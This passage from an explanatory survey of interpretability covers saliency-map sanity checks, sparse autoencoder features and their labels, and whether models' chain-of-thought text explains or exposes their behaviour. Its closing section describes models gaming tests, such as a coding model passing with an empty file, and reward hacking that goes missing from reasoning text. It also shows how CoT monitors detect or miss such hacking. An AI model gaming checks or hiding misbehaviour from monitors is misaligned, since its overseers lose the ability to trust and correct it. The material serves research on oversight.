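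Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise another objection, about the choice of images. A digit image contains nothing but the digit, so even an untrained network responds mostly to the digit, and faithful maps of the trained and untrained networks may look alike. They built tasks with two objects in each picture. In one task, each picture paired an object that determined the label, such as a cup of espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. With both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps of the untrained network highlighted both objects, so both methods passed. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and the trained network was right only about 77% of the time, but it is enough to show that the original failure depended partly on the choice of images.

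Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A common measure of the similarity between two maps depends on how they vary together. Pure noise doesn't vary with anything, so a method that draws random speckles would get nearly the best possible score. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of water, the patch is irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomization. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer, so randomizing that layer changes the output very little.

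Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with a check in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation did better on this check than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which also does badly under randomization and well under blurring, so they had an interest in the outcome. The blurring check has its own bias, because blurring the main object usually lowers the score. A method that merely finds objects could therefore do well without using the learned weights.

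They propose treating the randomization test as pass or fail. They also suggest measuring change only in the parts of the image that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through the bypass connections. They concede that these refinements have to be adapted to each type of network, which makes the test less general than the original.

Researchers have since done more to extend the tests than to fix them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods that remove parts of the input, such as LIME and SHAP, reliably pass the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the layer-by-layer version on a newer type of image network. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since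 a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand. That is probably the strongest claim the tests can support, and Yona and Greenfeld's results show that even a failure needs checking on other images.

### Why an outlined object is convincing

An *edge detector* is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several heatmaps and found a striking resemblance.

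They also explain how a heatmap can show edges even when the network has learned nothing. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. Across a uniform area such as sky, the same positions are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filters are random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

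When a photograph has one object in the middle, a heatmap that outlines the object is weak evidence about the model, because almost anything that responds to edges will outline it. A viewer who knows that the picture shows a horse, and expects a good classifier to use the horse, may still conclude from the outline that the model does so, but that conclusion comes partly from her own expectations.

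The usual ways of judging heatmaps favour such outlines. Smilkov and colleagues preferred maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. Selvaraju and colleagues scored Grad-CAM partly by how well it located objects in photographs. Both criteria would penalise a faithful map of the horse classifier for highlighting the tag. A more informative check is to compute the same map, in the same colours, for a copy of the network with random weights. If the map still outlines the horse, the outline does not come from anything the network learned.

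### Attribution for large language and vision models

These methods are still used on much larger models, mostly as components of newer methods or as baselines. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests its own method on six language models and also describes occlusion, gradient times input, and a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. It also describes ReAgent, which replaces a word with plausible alternatives instead of a blank. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which adapts the Grad-CAM idea of weighting internal signals by their gradients. Grad-ELLM computes a map for each token the model generates, then combines the maps.

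The same work identifies a flaw in a common test of such maps. The test keeps each word of the prompt with a probability equal to its score, then checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If one method gives ten words an average score of 0.8 and another gives them 0.4, the test keeps about eight words for the first method and four for the second. The first method may do better only because more of the prompt is left. The proposed evaluation controls for how much text each method retains.

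Attribution is harder when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links each token the model writes to the earlier ones and traces influence back through the chain. This improved five existing attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, across two question-answering datasets and two 8-billion-parameter models. The comparisons measured how the model's output changed when the researchers altered the input, not whether a person could follow the attributions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies token attribution to the reasoning of models that take both images and text.

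For such models, a practitioner can also ask for a heatmap of the image for a single word in the answer. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) tests its maps by deleting the top 10% of pixels and measuring how far the log-probability of the word falls. In one small model, it fell by 1.21 with the paper's maps and by 0.87 with class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. In another model of similar size, class activation mapping produced a drop of only 0.16, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

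*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from models that answer questions about medical scans. It checked whether the maps overlapped with marked abnormalities more than with boxes placed elsewhere, whether they matched outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every one of these models failed at least one check, while older types of classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Failing either of the first two checks could mean that the map is wrong or that the model ignores the abnormality, but failing the third is evidence against the map itself.

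*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients don't answer the question people usually have about a coloured word, which is how the output would change without it. Removing a word is a large change, and a gradient describes the effect of a tiny one. Running the model without the word answers the question directly, but may give the model an input unlike anything in its training. The paper proposes training the model on masked text from the start, so that its output with a word missing is meaningful. Someone judging an existing model would have to retrain it to use this method.

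## Features inside neural networks

A heatmap can show which words of a prompt affected a language model's answer, but not what the network computed from them. To find out, some researchers look for internal features, such as one for coffee or one for regret, in the activations between the prompt and the answer. The practitioner then reads a label and a page of examples for each feature instead of a colour for each word.

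### Why one neuron responds to several things

The simplest unit to inspect is a single neuron, which supplies one number in the list of activations. A researcher can collect the texts that make this number high and look for what they have in common. Often the texts share no theme, because the neuron responds to several unrelated topics.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. These directions overlap, but they rarely interfere with each other because any one text involves only a few concepts.

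Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents coffee as the direction (1, 0), tennis as (0, 1) and mourning as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for coffee and mourning, and the second for tennis and mourning. Someone who reads the texts that activate the second neuron will find some about tennis and some about mourning.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few internal features out of many. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe its two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a list f of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

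f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most features inactive. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one internal feature. In a common version, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |f<sub>i</sub>|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features. Other versions keep only the k strongest features instead of using a penalty.

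In the two-neuron example, the activations (3, 4) could mean coffee at strength 3 and tennis at strength 4. They could also mean mourning at strength 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both readings rebuild the activations exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first reading and 0.5 for the second, so training favours mourning.

Real autoencoders are much larger. Kim and colleagues studied one that turns 3,584 activations in the language model Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of such features are active at once. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features for its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

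The same arithmetic can produce faulty features. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for whatever else is particular to the word "short". The word would activate the two features at strengths 3 and 4, but a single feature for "short" at strength 5 again incurs a smaller penalty. The general feature then stays inactive on this word and in effect means "starts with S, except for 'short'". Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that, in a simplified case with two features, both the penalty and the k-strongest rule favour absorption. They add a term to the loss that discourages the autoencoder from spreading one concept over several similar features across many texts. This reduced absorption without worsening the reconstruction, although their proof that it helps depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the feature pairs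 they checked.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different features, and the features that seem most important may be the least stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured a feature's importance as the rise in the model's prediction error when the feature was set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

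Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in some models' activations. An autoencoder can build this direction from many different sets of features, and each run found a different set. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models recurred across runs. The direction also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoder accounted for 99.96% of all variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. Two Gemma models, in which the direction is less dominant, had stable top features from the start.

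### What a feature page displays

Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for each internal feature of many autoencoders. One of these is feature 9463 in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which carries the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". A page of this kind gives a practitioner four sorts of evidence:

- The *top-activating texts* are the passages in which the feature was strongest, with darker colour on the words that activated it more.
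- A histogram shows the spread of activation strengths, and a percentage gives the share of all tokens on which the feature is active.
- A list of *promoted output words* shows which next words the feature makes more likely. The software multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to convert its final activations into a score for every possible token. This is a shortcut, because it leaves out whatever the layers in between do to the feature's contribution.
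- *Steering* turns the feature up or down. The software adds a multiple c of the feature's direction w to the activations, h′ = h + c × w, and lets the model continue a text. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

The first two concern the inputs that activate the feature, and the other two concern its effect on the output. A feature's inputs can be easy to interpret while its effect is puzzling, or the reverse. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's 2024 work reporting that a feature's activation strength predicts its effect on the output much less well than a direct estimate of that effect does. Most labels are still based only on the texts that activate the feature.

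### How people and language models write and score labels

To label a feature, a person reads the top-activating texts, guesses what the coloured words have in common, and checks the guess against the other evidence. Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. Jin and colleagues show the model 15 passages with the activating words marked and ask for one sentence of at most 30 words. In their example, the passages mention a round bowl, a circular cross section and the circular craters of the Moon, and the label refers to words for round or circular shapes.

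A second language model then acts as judge. It receives the label and 15 new passages, and lists those in which it predicts the feature will be active. The label scores well if these predictions are correct. One of the new passages in the example mentions the eleventh round of a sporting series. Based on the label, the judge should leave this passage out. If it is active there anyway, the feature may be responding to the word "round" rather than the shape.

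Kim and colleagues use three scores, each with a chance level of 0.5. For the *detection* score, the judge separates passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. For the *fuzz* score, the judge separates passages with the right words marked from passages with random words marked. The *embedding* score compares numerical representations of the label and the passages, so it needs no judge. A label that captures the topic of the passages but misses the specific words can have a high detection score and a low fuzz score.

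Jin and colleagues checked whether a language model is a fair judge by having three people do the same work for 30 features. Each person described the features and made 450 predictions. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time on average. The scores each person gave the features agreed less closely with GPT-5-mini's, with correlations averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

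The match rate is inflated because many of the passages are easy to judge. Nine of the 15 in the published example have nothing to do with round things. The correlation better indicates whether a language model would rank the features as a person would, but it covers only 30 features. Even when agreement is high, the labels can be wrong, because people and language models can miss the same pattern when they look at the same passages.

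### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 words of a text sample and the page describing it shows the 20 strongest cases. These are 0.2% of the total, and the feature may respond to something else at moderate strength. Anthropic's researchers suspected in 2023 that some of their features had further meanings at low activations. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking five examples from each quarter of the range of strengths.

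The choice of texts also affects what a feature appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the strongest examples of a single neuron or direction in BERT, an early language model, could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its strongest examples can share a property that the direction does not represent in general. The study was done before sparse autoencoders became common in this work, but a feature page built from one collection of texts has the same weakness.

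In photographs, several properties often occur in the same place. If a feature is active on a bird's spotted breast, it may represent the presence of spots, their density or their colour. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested which evidence best separates such possibilities. They turned internal features of image models up and down, converted the altered activations back into pictures, and compared these pictures with other kinds of evidence. A language model then had to say which of two similar new images would activate the feature more, a task on which guessing gives 50%. For one image model, DINOv3, the percentages of correct answers were:

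| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs (NABirds) | Everyday images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Text label only | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Strongest examples | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Strongest examples and altered pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weak examples | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All examples and altered pictures | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Examples with low activation helped more than the altered pictures and are much easier to produce. On ImageNet, the altered pictures lowered accuracy. A language model did the judging, so the figures do not measure how much practitioners would gain from each kind of evidence.

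### Features that miss what their labels describe

Even a perfect set of activating examples shows only when a feature is active, not when it fails to activate on text that fits its label. In an invented example, a feature page displays 20 passages, and the label "complaints about late deliveries" fits 19 of them. An engineer writes 100 new complaints about late deliveries, and the feature is active on only 40. If she uses it to count such complaints, she will miss 60% of them. If she turns it off and the model answers complaints as before, she may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

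The two percentages are compatible because the first is the feature's precision among its strongest examples and the second is its recall, which researchers in this area call *sensitivity*. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) estimates sensitivity without a label, so that a bad label can't be mistaken for a bad feature. For each feature, a language model is given 15 activating passages and writes ten new ones like them. The estimate is the share of the new passages that activate the feature.

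Tian and colleagues applied this to 2,061 features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The invented feature above would be among the 82, and neither its label nor its score would reveal its low sensitivity.

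Low sensitivity could also mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. Human raters checked this by comparing new passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. At least one rater was an author of the study, but the blinding makes bias less of a concern.

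These figures probably understate the problem for autoencoders as a whole. Tian and colleagues left out features that were active too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often became inactive when the passage was shortened to about 20 tokens. This removed 79% of the features in the widest autoencoders. Among the remaining features, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Wider autoencoders give more specific features, but on average those features miss more of the cases they should catch.

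### Repeating Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1

Anthropic's 2024 work made internal features widely known, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work directly because they had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results on Llama 3.1 8B with public autoencoders. These have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

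The tests supported the basic results. The coffee feature in layer 18 was active on "coffee", "espresso" and their German and Japanese equivalents. Its activation rose steadily over four sets of sentences that ranged from quantum physics to cappuccino. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with text about margaritas, but wrote about coffee when the feature was turned up. Turning the feature down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. More abstract features also worked, including one for regret and mourning and one for phrases such as "would have".

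Other features did not fit their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin" because it responded to the letters "coff". A Morocco feature responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A feature with a label about exposure to hazards and influential experiences was also active on photographic exposure. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". The feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

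Features with similar labels did not necessarily behave similarly. Layer 18 alone had five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on each list of terms. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the lists. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee", but were active on different words and changed the output in different ways.

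Steering was also unpredictable. The baseline model named baseball as its favourite sport. With a tennis feature at strength 1, it named soccer, and it named tennis only at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5, but tea at 6 and 8, by which point the grammar was starting to fail. A feature for pigeons led the model to name the American robin as an example of a bird.

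Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common the failures are. The steering examples also show only one continuation for each strength. Language models choose words partly at random, and a small push unrelated to the topic can change the answer, so the switch from baseball to soccer may not reflect the tennis feature's meaning. The mismatches between labels and activations are stronger evidence, because anyone can check them by running the same words through the model. They show that a fluent label and a few good examples are not enough to identify a feature that is safe to rely on.

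### Where automatic labelling fails

A feature's label may be poor because the language model that wrote it overlooked a pattern, or because the feature has no clear pattern to describe. Better prompts can fix the first problem, but only a better autoencoder can fix the second. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool that helps people tell the two problems apart.

For each feature, DECODE displays 20 activating passages, labels from three different language models and three scores for each label. The user first compares pairs of similar features to see whether they divide one concept arbitrarily. She then judges whether the labels fit the passages. If they don't, she decides whether the labels missed a pattern in the words or the context, or whether the passages have no pattern. A classifier learns from her answers and categorises the features she hasn't inspected.

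Three researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders each spent about two hours judging features from a set of 16,384 in Gemma 2 9B. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements, and a classifier judged the remaining features. In the combined results, 45% to 51% of the features were described well by their labels. Another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern, by far the most common fault.

Comparing features side by side revealed faults that people would have missed by reading one feature's page at a time. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, but the split was arbitrary. A practitioner who relied on the first feature to find all "sta" words would have missed "state", the most common exception, and would have seen no sign of the gap on that feature's page.

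The order in which people looked at the evidence also mattered. One researcher read the phrases the three language models agreed on before reading the passages, and later had to reverse three judgements. In one case, the researcher rejected labels that referred to something "missing" after finding few matches, then noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The other two researchers, who formed their own idea first, made no such reversals.

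The percentages for the whole autoencoder are rough. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 reference features, which one of them labelled with the help of a language model. Their measure combines precision and recall and averages over the five categories, with 1 as a perfect score. The researchers' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of those judgements scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues note that the reference features were unusually hard cases. Even so, the result is better evidence that incoherent features are common than it is for any exact percentage.

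People were better than the automatic scores at finding incoherent features. A rule based on the scores found only 10% of the incoherent features in the reference set and accepted 58% of them as well explained. In their sessions, the researchers each found between 67% and 87%. Some of the incoherent features may still have a meaning that the passages don't reveal. For example, if a feature mainly makes certain next words more likely, the texts that activate it may look unrelated, and the words it promotes would be a better guide to its meaning.

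### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can accept most of these findings and still defend the method, because they treat a label as a hypothesis to test. Anthropic researchers described automatic labels this way in a 2024 study of steering, and turned features up and down to see whether the output changed as the labels implied. Turning up a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered the model's score on a test of social bias. They also warned that a feature with a label about discrimination may affect discriminatory output in an unpredictable direction.

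The coffin example shows how such a test can correct a label. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" feature, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Suppressing a feature for coffee would not be expected to have this effect. The label was wrong, and the activations and the intervention together supported a better one.

Researchers have also used internal features to make findings that they could confirm in other ways. Anthropic's researchers studied a model as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They found active features for Bryant, Los Angeles and California, the steps that a person would expect, but acknowledged that few cases were this clear. Others have used internal features to find spurious signals in classifiers, and teams that audited a model with a deliberately hidden objective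 used them to help uncover that objective.

This defence works better for some uses than for others. An engineer searching for faults needs only one good lead, which she can confirm by changing the input and watching the output. A feature active on 40% of the relevant texts may be enough. An engineer who wants to certify that a model never relies on a customer's religion can't use the same feature, because its inactivity on the other 60% would be mistaken for evidence that the model was ignoring religion. Steering a model to keep it safe demands even more, since the feature has to work at a known strength on untested texts. Ronge and colleagues therefore argue that safety research should put less effort into what a feature represents and more into measuring how changing it affects the output. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects in patients,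 even if nobody fully understands how it works.

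## Reading a language model's reasoning text

*Reasoning text*, also called chain of thought or CoT, is the series of steps that many language models write before they answer. It is in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a label before people can use it, as an internal feature does. Developers read it because it can contain things that the answer leaves out. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), phrases such as "Let's hack" have exposed misbehaviour, and the text often shows when a model is only imitating the goals its developers want. Reading it has also helped developers find bugs in the software around a model and tests that did not reflect how the model behaves in real use.

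Suppose a coding model passes a test without doing the task, and its reasoning text contains the sentence "the test only checks that the file exists, so an empty file will do". An engineer reads this, opens the file and finds it empty. She found the fault by reading the text, but confirmed it by checking the file. She has not shown that the sentence caused the model to leave the file empty, because the model might have done the same with the sentence deleted.

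Reasoning text can contain useful evidence about a model's behaviour even if a reader can't tell from it how the model produced its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is whether the text allows someone to detect dangerous actions. However, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model.

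### Asking people which step mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They treated each sentence as a step and defined influence by deletion. Let q be the problem, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>t−1</sub> the steps before a target step s<sub>t</sub>, and M the model's next step. An earlier step s<sub>c</sub> is a cause of the target if

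M(q, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t−1</sub>) ≉ M(q, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t−1</sub> without s<sub>c</sub>)

where ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers deleted one step, left the others in place and had the model write the target step again. They used *deterministic decoding*, in which the software always takes the most probable next token, so that chance could not change the result. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change, and the researchers left out the cases in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

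The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, working on 15 grade-school arithmetic problems. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose the earlier step whose removal would change it:

- A remarks that James is doing sprints.
- B restates the problem, including the length of each sprint.
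- C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D proposes to start by understanding the components.

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious one because it contains the 60 metres. Without C, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find", and participants saw this replacement as a hint. Deleting B makes no such difference, probably because the model can still get the length from the problem.

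Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions of this kind. They chose correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scores did not differ significantly by whether people had a scientific or technical background, how often they used AI tools, or whether they had seen reasoning text before. People who took longer over a question did no better on it.

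Agreement among participants was not a good guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same step, and that step was correct on 10 of the 25 (40%). The abstract gives 42%, but the introduction and results section both give 40%, and 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Random guesses would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time, so this result is not clearly better than chance.

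Participants scored 37.8% on the DeepSeek-R1 texts and 20.9% on the Qwen-3 texts. Levy and colleagues call the difference significant, although their analysis allowed for variation between participants but not between questions. With about 25 questions per model, a few unusually hard ones could account for much of the gap.

### What the deletion test measures

The participants were not model developers. A developer who debugs language models every day may have learned that filler sentences can change what comes next, and could rerun the model instead of guessing. General experience with AI didn't help the participants, which makes a large advantage for developers less likely but doesn't rule one out.

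The problems were also very easy. Both models solved all of them, so the reasoning text may have contributed little to their answers. Even if a model can answer correctly without a given sentence, it may use that sentence to choose its next phrase, and the deletion test counts that as influence. In one question about a dance class, the target step was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model instead started to calculate 25% of 16 as a decimal, which is another way to get the same result.

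Deterministic decoding can make such changes look larger than they are. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of continuing with one sentence and a 49% chance of continuing with another. If a deletion reverses these percentages, the software switches from the first sentence to the second every time, although the model's tendencies have barely changed. When a person says that the sprint calculation relies on the 60 metres, they mean that the total would be wrong without this number. Deleting B can't test that claim, because the number also appears in the problem. Permutation importance had the same difficulty with the two copies of the bank's employment column.

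Some mistakes don't come from these features of the test. In another problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target step multiplies 4 by 20. Most people chose the step about Charleston, but the correct choice was the step stating that Seattle has 20 sheep, an ordinary premise of the calculation. In a third problem, deleting the opening "Okay, let's see." also removed a later "Wait, is that right?", and the model went straight to a conclusion. Hardly anyone would expect this from reading the text, yet such a check could affect the answer.

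The experiment shows that educated readers can't reliably predict how an edit to a model's reasoning will change its next sentence. An engineer who removes the step that looks responsible for a later one will often remove the wrong step. The experiment doesn't show that the readers misunderstood the arithmetic or would miss a written plan to cheat.

### Steps that change the answer

Two other studies measured influence by running the model many times. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used ten mathematics problems that their model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They generated 100 continuations with a given sentence and 100 without it, and compared the final answers. From the second group, they kept only continuations in which the model had replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. Sentences that contained a plan or returned to an earlier doubt affected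 the answer more than calculations did. A necessary calculation may have little influence by this measure, because the plan before it has already made the calculation almost certain to appear.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each reasoning step changes the chance that the model reaches its original final answer. They estimated the chance before and after each step from 50 continuations. In a geometry problem, two sentences in which the model wondered whether it had made an error looked equally important. The first didn't change the chance, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

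Steps that clearly moved the chance by more than ten points were rare, at 1.8% of steps in the main test. They were less common in the easy arithmetic collection that Levy and colleagues used than in harder ones, which supports the objection about easy problems. But influential steps were still hard to identify from the text. Du and colleagues trained language models to find them and examined the 0.5% of steps that the better models ranked highest. Of these steps, 55% to 60% were influential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. The models may have done better on wrong answers partly because the influential step was often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to spot. Most of the texts came from a small model, but careless reading is unlikely to be the only cause of a difficulty that affects both people and trained language models.

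*GPO* (2025), which describes a training method that identifies critical steps in reasoning, reports a more encouraging result. Fifty students looked at five problems and chose the step most critical to each final answer from four options. On average, 66% of them picked the step that the method had identified, ranging from 44% to 88% depending on the problem. People may be better at finding a critical step than at predicting the effect of a deletion, but five problems are too few to establish this. The students' agreement with the method also doesn't show that either was right about the model.

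In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) give an account of why a model's reasoning text can be essential to its answer without explaining how the model reached it. A language model carries nothing from one token to the next except the tokens themselves. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each wipe. The board holds what the person needs to continue, but much of the thinking never appears on it.

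Their numerical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that writes the numbers in order needs the first five to compute the sixth, but a reader who sees only the list can't be certain of the rule. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. Language models don't necessarily use such a code, but the example shows that intermediate results can be correct and useful without describing the computation.

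### Detecting misbehaviour

A monitor that only has to detect misbehaviour can succeed with much less. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) supports this with a large experiment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Using a clue stood in for behaviour a developer would want to detect. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer openly, while others took several steps to decode.

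METR's researchers examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without reasoning text. They found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps of decoding it. They then built an automatic detector from OpenAI's o3 model, which was given the problem, the reasoning text and the answer but not the clue. The detector identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of the others.

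Reasoning text can be useful even when it gives a false account. In a hypothetical example from METR, a model is given the hint "7 + 8 * 2", and its reasoning text falsely says the calculation came from a dream. The text then multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7. These steps have nothing to do with the original problem, so a monitor can still notice them. Zaman and Srivastava defend reasoning text on different grounds in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that leaving out a hint makes the text incomplete, which is not the same as unfaithful.

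The detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. METR used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and the runs without clues involved problems that the models could sometimes solve. These two groups may have been easier to separate than honest and dishonest work on the same task. Even at METR's rates, most flags would be false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 involved misbehaviour, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. The number of false alarms matters for a system like the one Tarre (2026) describes in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, which reads agents' reasoning and actions and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

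METR's argument is strongest for behaviour too complex for a model to carry out without writing anything down. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds a similar pattern in *reward hacking*, where a model earns its training reward in a way the designers did not intend. The intention to hack often appears in the reasoning text when the hack takes many steps, but is often missing when it is simple.

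Training can also remove evidence of a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained with rewards that favoured behaviour other than the stated task. Monitors caught this reward hacking when the reasoning text was long and included a draft of the answer. They often missed it when the text appeared to follow the instructions or had shrunk to almost nothing. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, because the text often lacked evidence for either monitor to find.

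Researchers have tested human readers less often than automatic monitors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people whether a model's reasoning about a moral situation contained an error. Each person judged one case, with the situation shown in a picture and a short text. They flagged 69% of the reasoning texts with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the reasoning texts without errors. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error.

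These figures show that people notice many of the faults that researchers plant in a text. They do not measure how often people discover that a real model is misbehaving. The low detection rate for missing steps is still a concern, because Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common type of error in the unedited reasoning of six models.

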